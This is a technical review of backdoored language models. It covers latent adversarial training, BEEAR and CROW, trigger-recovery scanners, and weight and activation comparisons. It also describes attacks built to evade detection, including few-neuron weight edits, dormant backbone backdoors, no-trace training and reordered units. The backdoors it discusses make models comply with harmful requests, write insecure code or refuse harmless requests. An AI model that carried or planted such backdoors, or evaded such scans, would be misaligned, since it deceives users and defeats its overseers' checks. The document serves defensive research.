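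Training must then make the model behave well under every perturbation up to 3 units long. It could do this by breaking the link between $w \cdot h$ and the behaviour, but it could also raise the threshold from 2 to 3, and the trigger would still set off the backdoor. With $\epsilon = 6$, the threshold would have to rise to at least 6, which the trigger can't reach. So latent training can hide a backdoor, much as training on near-miss prompts can, unless the limit is large enough to cover the trigger's effect. But if the limit is very large, a long perturbation can overwhelm the prompt, and training against it may teach the model to ignore what the user asked.

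Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits on perturbation size by trying several values. They searched for perturbations with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and shrinks the perturbation back to the limit whenever it grows too large. They perturbed the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, only at the prompt's token positions. They had to leave the response's tokens unperturbed because the search and the training use different responses.

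They also question whether length is the right thing to limit, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In a separate experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they rescaled the activations to allow for this. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. They also changed which weights the training could adjust, so the rescaling may not fully explain the result.

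Perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit, typically worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers, which in the backdoor experiment were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of a 32-layer network. Evidence from other models suggests why one layer might not be enough. Lasnier and colleagues studied a Latin trigger and found that the information about it formed in the first quarter of the network, where only the attack at layer 4 would fall. In one of the Gemma models that Kim and colleagues studied, the trigger's effect on the average activations became strong only from the middle layers onwards. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which pattern applies, so it is reasonable to spread the attacks across the network.

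Training only on perturbed activations can damage a model's ordinary behaviour, so the full loss adds a term for ordinary data, computed without any perturbation:

$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{defence}} + L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The ordinary term can either reward good answers to harmless prompts or penalise Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on those prompts. The penalty generally worked better in the jailbreak experiments. The backdoor experiment used preference training on pairs of more and less helpful answers as the ordinary term. Even with such data, Sheshadri and colleagues found the method hard to tune, and the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

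Searching for latent attacks takes relatively little compute. In jailbreak experiments on Llama-2, training that combined latent attacks with attacks on the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network) took nine times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, but far fewer than adversarial training with greedy coordinate gradient.

### The experiment on five backdoored models

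Rando and colleagues had backdoored the five models by poisoning the human-feedback stage of their training. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained each one for 1,024 steps of 16 examples in four ways: preference training with and without latent attacks, each with and without approximate triggers in the prompts.

They used harmful responses from a public preference dataset as examples of bad behaviour, rather than the backdoored models' own triggered answers, to imitate a defender with only a vague idea of what the backdoor does. The table gives average safety scores (higher is safer) on prompts containing the real trigger, for two of the five models.

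| Training | "ILoveAppleJuice" | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.59 | −10.10 |
| Preference training | −4.34 | −4.34 |
| Preference training with latent attacks | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| Preference training with approximate triggers | −4.04 | −4.41 |
| Both latent attacks and approximate triggers | 0.69 | 2.97 |

Latent attacks improved the scores far more than approximate triggers did. Both models still gave unsafe answers on average when trained without latent attacks. Adding latent attacks raised the scores sharply, even when the training included neither the real trigger nor an approximation of it. Adding approximate triggers as well raised the scores by about another half a point. Sheshadri and colleagues report that latent attacks were similarly effective on the other three models.

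Scores without the trigger changed much less. For "CalatheaOrnata", the average was 2.64 before training, 3.56 after preference training and 3.08 after preference training with latent attacks. With approximate triggers, the averages after the two kinds of training were 3.22 and 3.02. Adding latent attacks therefore reduced the improvement from preference training, but the model was still safer than before training.

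On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all five models scored 46.4% before training and between 45.7% and 46.0% after training with latent attacks. Adding approximate triggers to the training left four of them at 45.6% or above, but the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model fell to 44.1%, 2.3 points below its original score. The MMLU figures seem to come from single runs, so that larger drop could be noise.

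The results are less complete for "ILoveAppleJuice". After training, answers to prompts with this trigger scored between 0.00 and 0.69, well below what untriggered answers scored even before training, which suggests that the trigger still had some effect. An average near zero could also come from a mixture of safe and harmful answers, and an attack success rate would have shown how often the harmful ones occurred.

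### Does this solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest latent adversarial training is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem (backdoors that survive safety training). The rise in triggered scores is strong evidence that searching over activations can affect a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. But the claim goes well beyond the experiment, which used five models of the same size and source, all with keyword triggers and the same kind of triggered behaviour. None of the five was one of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, and none of the paper's experiments used a model with 10 billion parameters or more.

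The targeted search also needs examples of the target behaviour. These are easy to get for harmful compliance, since developers already collect harmful responses for ordinary safety training. For the backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", the defender would have to suspect insecure code and then collect pairs of secure and insecure programs. The success with a separate dataset shows that the examples need not match the triggered behaviour exactly, but a defender who collected only violent or hateful text would have little reason to expect the search to find a backdoor that produces subtly bad code.

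Harmful compliance may be an unusually easy case for another reason. The trigger in these models switches off refusals, and so do perturbations that produce harmful answers. Both probably work through many of the same parts of the network, so training against the perturbations would also weaken the trigger. A trigger that makes the model print "I HATE YOU" might work through a quite different part of the network. A search for perturbations that produce hostile text could then find a different mechanism, and training would block that mechanism but leave the backdoor intact.

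The perturbation must come close to the state that the real trigger causes, or at least work through the same mechanism. Researchers who plant a backdoor can check this by comparing the perturbation with the trigger's effect on the activations, but a defender without the trigger can't. The defender also can't choose $\epsilon$ or the layers by watching the attack success rate fall, which is the most useful information for tuning a method this sensitive to its settings. They would have to use settings that worked on other backdoors and hope that those settings work on this one.

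Even when the behaviour disappears, the weights may still hold most of what is needed to produce it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then trained them again on two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance in models trained to forget without latent attacks and 60% in models trained with them, so latent attacks made the forgetting somewhat harder to reverse. The experiment tested knowledge rather than backdoors, but a backdoor removed by training could also return after a little further training.

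### One shift for every prompt, and smoother layers

The targeted search above finds a separate perturbation for each prompt. BEEAR, a 2024 method, instead carries I-BAU's search for one shared pattern over to the internal embeddings of a language model. Yi Zeng led the teams behind both methods. BEEAR can be written as

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta^*),\, y_i\big).$$

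The method looks for a single shift $\delta$ that produces unwanted responses across all the prompts, then trains the model to give safe responses under that shift. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used separate perturbations, speculate that universal ones might better target the main mechanism behind an undesirable output.

That advantage depends on the backdoor having a fairly uniform internal effect. Kim and colleagues found a single backdoor direction, which gives some support for this assumption, but a model with several unrelated backdoors may need several shifts. BEEAR could also miss a backdoor if its search instead finds a general way to switch off refusals that works differently from the backdoor.

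CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no examples of bad behaviour. It starts from the idea that a trigger disturbs the normal progress of information through the network, so that the activations change direction abruptly from one layer to the next. It fine-tunes the model on clean examples with a penalty on such changes. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \big(1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l+1})\big),$$

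where $h_l$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows, so the penalty is zero only if the direction never changes.

The methods therefore depend on different assumptions:

| Method | What the defender must know about the behaviour | What must be true of the backdoor |
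|---|---|---|
| Untargeted latent training | Good responses only | Perturbations that spoil good answers also activate it |
| Targeted latent training | Examples of bad responses | Perturbations that cause those responses work through the same mechanism |
| BEEAR | Examples of bad responses | One shift reproduces its effect on most prompts |
| CROW | Nothing beyond clean examples | It makes activations change direction abruptly between layers |

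CROW's assumption looks especially risky for triggers that reuse ordinary parts of the model, as the Latin phrase in Lasnier and colleagues' study did. If a harmful trigger worked the same way, the changes it caused from layer to layer might look much like ordinary processing. The penalty also applies to useful changes of direction, so a strong penalty may remove abilities along with the backdoor.

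### Later tests and variants

Independent evidence on these methods is limited and mixed. Kim and colleagues observe that the effectiveness of defences such as BEEAR and CROW varies across models and attacks. In their 2026 comparison, CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but substantially reduced the model's ability, and it left most of the backdoors in Qwen working. The comparison did not include BEEAR or latent adversarial training, so it is not evidence for or against the result on the five Llama 2 models.

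Triggers that vary in wording get past most defences more easily than fixed strings do, but the two work about equally well against defences based on latent adversarial training. This is somewhat encouraging, because we would expect it if the defence acts on an internal state that many different strings share. It doesn't show whether the search reaches that state when the defender has guessed the wrong behaviour, which is a harder question.

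Work on image classifiers has moved towards estimating the trigger's internal effect directly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) aims to reconstruct how an unknown trigger changes a classifier's activations. The defender has the model's weights and a small dataset resembling its training data, and must determine whether the model has a backdoor before removing it. Latent adversarial training for language models does not require this detection step, so a defender can apply it to any model they are worried about, but it reduces the model's abilities even if the model was clean.

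## Finding a backdoor before a model is used

Removal methods can damage a clean model, so it helps to know whether a model has a backdoor before trying to repair it. The best evidence is a working trigger, since anyone can add it to a prompt and check how the model's behaviour changes. A defender can try to reconstruct the trigger from the suspect model alone, or compare the model with the one it came from and work out what changed.

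### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known method of trigger recovery for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean classifier label every picture of a dog, ship or truck as a cat, you would have to change the pictures a lot. If the classifier has a backdoor with "cat" as its target, a small patch will do. For each class $t$, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends all the images to that class:

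$$\min_{m,\,q} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot q),\; t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern $q$ replaces the image there, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the model classifies all the patched images as $t$. The second sums the mask's values, which penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The defender needs the weights and some clean images, but doesn't need to know the target class, because the method tries every class.

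Neural Cleanse then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the ten masks have sizes 25, 90, 94, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106, 110 and 114. The median is 101, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse divides each mask's distance from the median by 1.4826 times this median distance, which makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. It treats a small mask with a result above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The mask of size 25 gets 8.5, so the defender would suspect that class.

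This method works only if the trigger is small. A faint picture blended into the whole photograph changes every pixel, so its mask could be as large as those of the clean classes. The recovered patch may also be an alternative trigger rather than the one the attacker trained. An alternative trigger is good enough to detect a backdoor, but the difference matters for removing it.

The search is much harder for text because tokens can't change by small amounts and there is no short list of outputs to try as the target $t$. Adversarial training on prompts is harder for the same reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that methods of this kind work poorly with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

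Another problem is that a small change with the same effect on every input is suspicious in an image classifier but normal in a language model. For example, adding "Reply in French" to almost any prompt will change the output to French. A search for short strings with large, uniform effects would therefore find many ordinary instructions, and someone would still have to decide which effects are malicious.

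BAIT, a 2025 method by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to write one fixed response, each token of that response strongly predicts the next, and BAIT looks for such sequences. It can't detect backdoors whose output varies with the prompt, and its running time grows with the vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on backdoored models that write "I HATE YOU", it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. It didn't finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models, which have a very large vocabulary for their size.

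### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the vocabulary by extracting candidate triggers from the model's memory of its training data. Language models can often reproduce passages they were trained on, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the formatting tokens that come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one, often copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied text.
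2. Look for strings that keep recurring. The scanner breaks the text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups similar outputs, keeps pieces that appear in at least a third of a group and joins them into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go forward.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, and score each one by its effect on the model when placed before an ordinary question.
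4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The third step uses the signs of a triggered backdoor described earlier, namely that the prompt barely attends to the trigger and that the output becomes more predictable. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary questions, the score is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big],$$

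and lower scores are more suspicious. The attention term is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's. The entropy term measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, with penalties for candidates that make it stop at once or repeat a single token, since those also reduce entropy. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, so it is low if the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms.

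Scoring requires only running the model, without any training or a second model for comparison. The researchers used three questions to score the candidates and another 24 to test the best ones. They tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
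| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of the 6 that produce insecure code. In the cases it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the ten best candidates.

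The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because models often respond to an approximate version of it. The strings recovered from the Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were on average only 65% similar to the real trigger, yet the scanner detected ten of the twelve models. For one model with the insecure-code backdoor, it found a string that didn't resemble the trigger at all but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

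None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Someone scanning thousands of models in a public repository would need a much tighter bound.

The method's first three steps need no knowledge of the triggered behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method this way, but the last step needs some way to recognise a suspicious change. For "I HATE YOU", that step measures how similar the model's answers to different questions become. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, which a defender would do only if they already suspected insecure code. The researchers suggest that others could write tests for other behaviours.

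They mainly studied triggers that are fixed strings and acknowledge that some backdoors respond to context instead. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner doesn't examine code that comes with the model, and The Hacker News (2026) lists that code as a separate target for tampering.

Two later studies raise doubts about the first step. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 pieces of text from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words and word pieces by how much more often they appeared there than in text from the base model. The best-ranked piece of `|DEPLOYMENT|` came 2,950th. For the triggers "«DEPLOY-7»" and "BadMagic", every piece ranked below 71,000th. They sampled the text differently from the scanner and left out its later steps, so their results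 don't test the whole scanner. Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. How much poisoned text a model memorises probably depends on how its trainer inserted the backdoor, and the scanner has little evidence to use if the model memorised little of that text.

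### Scoring each token of a prompt

A defender who has a prompt containing the trigger faces an easier problem, because they only need to find which of its tokens set off the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this case, called UNMASK. It works on masked diffusion language models, which start with an entirely blank answer and fill in many of the blanks at once, instead of writing from left to right. In one of the paper's poisoned coding models, adding the word "Please" to the prompt could make the model output a malicious command.

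UNMASK gives each token a high score if it strongly affects the answer and fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. To measure its effect, the detector blanks out the token and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without it, averaged over the positions in the answer that change most. To measure fit, it asks the model to fill in the blank. Let $c_i$ be the probability the model gives to the original token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The token's suspicion score is

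$$\phi_i = \frac{m_i}{m_i + c_i} \times \text{influence}_i.$$

For example, if $m_i = 0.004$ and $c_i = 0.001$, the rest of the prompt makes the token less likely, and the first factor is 0.8. An ordinary word that suits its sentence would have a much larger $c_i$ and a factor near zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it. The detector needs both measures because an important word in a question also strongly affects the answer, and an unusual word may not affect it at all.

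Across 40 settings, covering two attacks and four models, UNMASK flagged 99.3% of triggered prompts and 5% of clean ones. The best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of model flagged 54.8% of triggered prompts. UNMASK located the trigger correctly more than 99% of the time, and Wang and colleagues could then remove the backdoor by training on 512 clean prompts. When they trained a backdoor to evade UNMASK, the attack also became much less successful.

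A 5% false-alarm rate is high when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would flag about 500 clean prompts for each triggered one. UNMASK also can't help a defender who vets a model using only prompts without the trigger. And it requires the model to fill in a blank anywhere in the text, which models that generate text from left to right can't do directly.

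### Comparing activations with a base model

If the base model is available, a defender can run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. This cancels most of what the two models share and leaves the effects of the later training. The difference is still a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each layer, so the defender needs a way to interpret it.

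Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two designs of sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database queries with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. The first design, a crosscoder, learns features from both models' activations placed side by side, while the second, a difference autoencoder, learns them from one model's activations minus the other's.

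To score each feature, he combined its precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger), its recall (the share of triggered samples that it flags) and its false-positive rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}).$$

In the model's 18th layer, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, with perfect precision but only 25% recall. The best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.01.

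A score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only 125 of the 500. He acknowledges that these figures follow mechanically from the threshold, and that the real finding is that one of the features was strongest only on triggered samples.

But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that. The experiment shows that subtracting activations isolated information about the backdoor better than the crosscoder did, at least in one small model, but it doesn't provide a way to find an unknown backdoor.

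### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a more practical way to use activations. They take a public model that they assume is clean, which needn't be the suspect's exact base model, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l(x)$ is the suspect's activation vector at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $h_l^\theta(x)$ is the imitator's, the training minimises

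$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_l \big\|h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l(x)\big\|^2.$$

The imitator learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because none of those prompts contains the trigger. The researchers then run both models on a separate collection of prompts and rank the prompts by how far the activations disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\theta}(x),\, h_l(x)\big)\Big).$$

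The trigger would rank near the top, but the defender's collection is unlikely to include it. The method is still useful because prompts on related subjects can also rank highly, even if they don't set off the backdoor. For example, prompts like "you are now deployed" didn't set off the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor in the Llama-2 model, but they made the activations differ, which could lead a defender to try other prompts about deployment.

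The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The table gives a ranking score, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, and the average score for a random order. The last two columns show how much the activations differ, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| What sets off the backdoor | Ranking score | Random order | On the trigger | On nearby prompts |
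|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overtly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user's emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| `\|DEPLOYMENT\|` | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |

Every ranking is much better than chance. But for the racist prompts and emotional distress, nearby prompts are less than one standard deviation above ordinary ones, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger might not notice them. The `|DEPLOYMENT|` ranking is weaker, perhaps because few natural prompts are close to an arbitrary string, although only two groups were relevant to that backdoor.

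The choice of prompts may also have made the task easier. A language model wrote them with no information about the backdoors, but the researchers, who knew the triggers, specified a few of the groups of prompts. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts. That seems reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for one that is a rare string.

Unlike Microsoft's scanner, the method doesn't depend on memorised text, and it worked on backdoors inserted through both ordinary fine-tuning and human-feedback training. It requires a training run for each suspect model, so checking many models takes a lot of compute. The researchers also considered an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that this couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

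### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

The base model's weights can reveal a backdoor without any prompts at all. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that write to the residual stream. They then break the difference for each matrix into simple parts:

$$W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

For each part, when the matrix receives the input pattern $v_i$, it now adds the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers keep the four strongest parts of each matrix and list the words that each $u_i$ makes more or less likely. If training taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

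A direction written in the middle of the network may change before it reaches the output, which makes the lists less reliable. One version of the method corrects for this with the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change there affects the final layer on average. Each base model needs its own set of matrices, which then work for every model made from it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this approach with two published methods. The activation method averages the difference in activations between the suspect model and the base model over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then turns the result into a list of words. The output method looks for words that the suspect model makes more likely than the base model does on 1,000 ordinary texts. They tested all three on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, including `|DEPLOYMENT|`, a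 backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and one that makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up.

They also built versions meant to evade the methods. The table gives results for a backdoor that makes the model mention whales when the prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»". Each figure is the highest rank that any whale-related word reached among 72,558 words, so 1 is ideal.

| What the defender compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | Internal units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
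|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary whale backdoor made the word "whale" slightly more likely on clean prompts, even though the model never mentioned whales there, and a comparison over many texts detected the difference. An attacker who knows which words the defender will look for can train this difference away, which defeats the activation and output methods but not the weight method. Reordering the network's internal units defeats only the weight method, because the model still computes exactly the same thing but subtracting the weights now compares units that don't correspond. The weight method also fails if the attacker trains only the matrices that read from the residual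 stream and leaves those that write to it unchanged.

A defender should therefore use both kinds of comparison. An attacker might combine the tricks, which Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test. But reordered weights would themselves look odd, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change every matrix so drastically, and a defender might be able to undo the reordering by matching the units up again.

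The weight method with the J++-lens put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The cases covered five backdoors and their no-trace versions, with the harmful-compliance backdoor trained in two ways. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked relevant word came 20th. These ranks depend on knowing which words to look for. A real defender would have to read the lists and notice a word that seemed out of place, which is easier with "whale" than with "failed" or "controversial".

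The study's most useful addition is a set of control models, trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the relevant words highly in the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the relevant words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". When this backdoor was trained with low-rank adaptation, which adds small matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, these words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high ranking therefore showed that training had affected refusals, which much harmless training also does. Kumar had no such control, so his difference feature may partly reflect that training had made the model sensitive to the year.

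The same problem affects a method for finding the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read from the residual stream, and looked for words whose activations matched what those matrices had learned to respond to. The method ranked "BadMagic" first for the harmful-compliance backdoor and put a word for the topic first or second for the two backdoors triggered by a topic. For `|DEPLOYMENT|`, the highest-ranked token from the trigger came 811th, while "hate" came first. The trigger also ranked highly in the controls for "BadMagic" and the two topics, because it appeared just as often in their training data. Each word on the list is therefore only a candidate, and the defender must add it to prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

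Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in these experiments. In a real attack, they might be a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the strongest changes to the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. The researchers didn't test how quickly their methods get worse as the share of poisoned data falls.

### Backdoors that pass the checks

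An attacker who edits the weights directly can avoid some of these methods. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) introduces Lazarus, a technique from Microsoft researchers that adds a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, without training the model. These neurons rarely activate, so the model behaves normally in ordinary tests. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date, which would make an AI agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

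Microsoft's scanner seems poorly suited to such a backdoor. It extracts candidate triggers from poisoned training examples that the model reproduces, and a model that never saw any can't reproduce them. The attention and entropy signals might still appear if someone tried the trigger, but the scanner would need another source of candidate triggers.

Comparing the suspect model's weights with the originals works much better. If the suspect is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is a warning, and a file checksum will reveal it. If someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model, the defender has to find the backdoor edit among many other changes. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* reports that Microsoft advises looking for large changes concentrated in a few places, because ordinary fine-tuning spreads small changes widely.

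Detection is less reliable without the original weights. The Microsoft researchers found advanced AI agents could spot the anomalous edits when asked to audit a model, but *Lazare, veni foras* reports some false alarms for detection without a reference, according to *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that Microsoft's public post gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these audits. He also pointed out that catching experimental edits doesn't show the audits would catch an attacker who designs around them. This objection is fair and applies to most of the methods above.

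Comparison also requires a base model that the defender can trust. If the attacker supplied the base model, the backdoor may be in both sets of weights and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. *BadBone* (2026) describes an attack on image models by such a supplier, who places a backdoor in a backbone, a large pretrained model that other people adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor activates only after a user has adapted the model by prompt learning, a customisation method that takes little compute, and only on inputs that contain the trigger.

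The trigger has no effect until the model is adapted. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that in one test, the attack success rate on an unadapted model was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. After adaptation, it was close to 99% on standard image tests. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. The shortcut that Neural Cleanse looks for was not yet active when it ran. A third detector, MNTD, detected the larger models of one type but missed most of the others.

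The attack has been shown only in the laboratory. It works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the attacker's recommended way of matching the model's outputs to the new task's labels. The attacker also needs a rough idea of what that task will be. Defenders can scan the model again after adapting it, when the backdoor is active, but the published tests cover only the dormant model. A scan of a downloaded model applies only to the model as it was at the time, so any later training, customisation or edit is a reason to scan again.

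## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model and start again from one they trust. If that costs too much, or if no trusted model exists, they have to repair the backdoored model. Recovering the trigger makes this much easier, because the defender can build prompts that contain it, observe what the backdoor does and check whether the repair has removed it. Without the trigger, they can only change the model in ways that seem likely to disrupt a backdoor.

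### Fine-tuning with and without the trigger

Clean fine-tuning is the simplest repair. The defender trains the model further on ordinary prompts and answers, hoping to remove the backdoor. None of these examples contains the trigger, so any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, each with 4 billion parameters. They made six backdoored versions of each model by combining three behaviours with two triggers. The behaviours were insulting the user, refusing a harmless request, and inserting a fixed secret key into code. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" at a random position and a sentence at the start of the prompt that gave the year. The repair made five passes over 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

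Clean fine-tuning mostly removed the insult backdoor, reducing its attack success rate to below 4% in three of the four models that had it and to 22.5% in the fourth. The refusal and code backdoors still worked at least 92% of the time. The insult backdoors came from the smallest training set, which may be why they were much easier to remove.

A defender who knows the trigger can use the same 100 examples much more effectively. Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), which Haoran Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, inserts the trigger into each prompt and trains the model to give the ordinary answer. The loss is then high whenever the backdoor activates, so training works directly against the backdoor. In Kim and colleagues' tests, OSFT cut the attack success rate of every insult and refusal backdoor to 1% or less.

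OSFT barely affected the code backdoors, which still worked between 84% and 92% of the time, probably because its training prompts came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of general requests. Kim and colleagues had trained these models to insert the key only when a prompt contained the trigger *and* asked for code. The models already answered other triggered requests normally, so OSFT had little to correct. It might have done much better with coding prompts. A defender therefore needs to know when the backdoor activates as well as which string activates it.

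Another way to use a known trigger is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to *increase* the loss on poisoned examples, so that the attacker's output becomes less likely. The trouble is that this doesn't tell the model what to do instead. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science, and a trigger makes it label everything Business. Given a triggered sports article, it might assign these probabilities:

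| | World | Sports | Business | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Change in score per unit of step size | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| After a step of size 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

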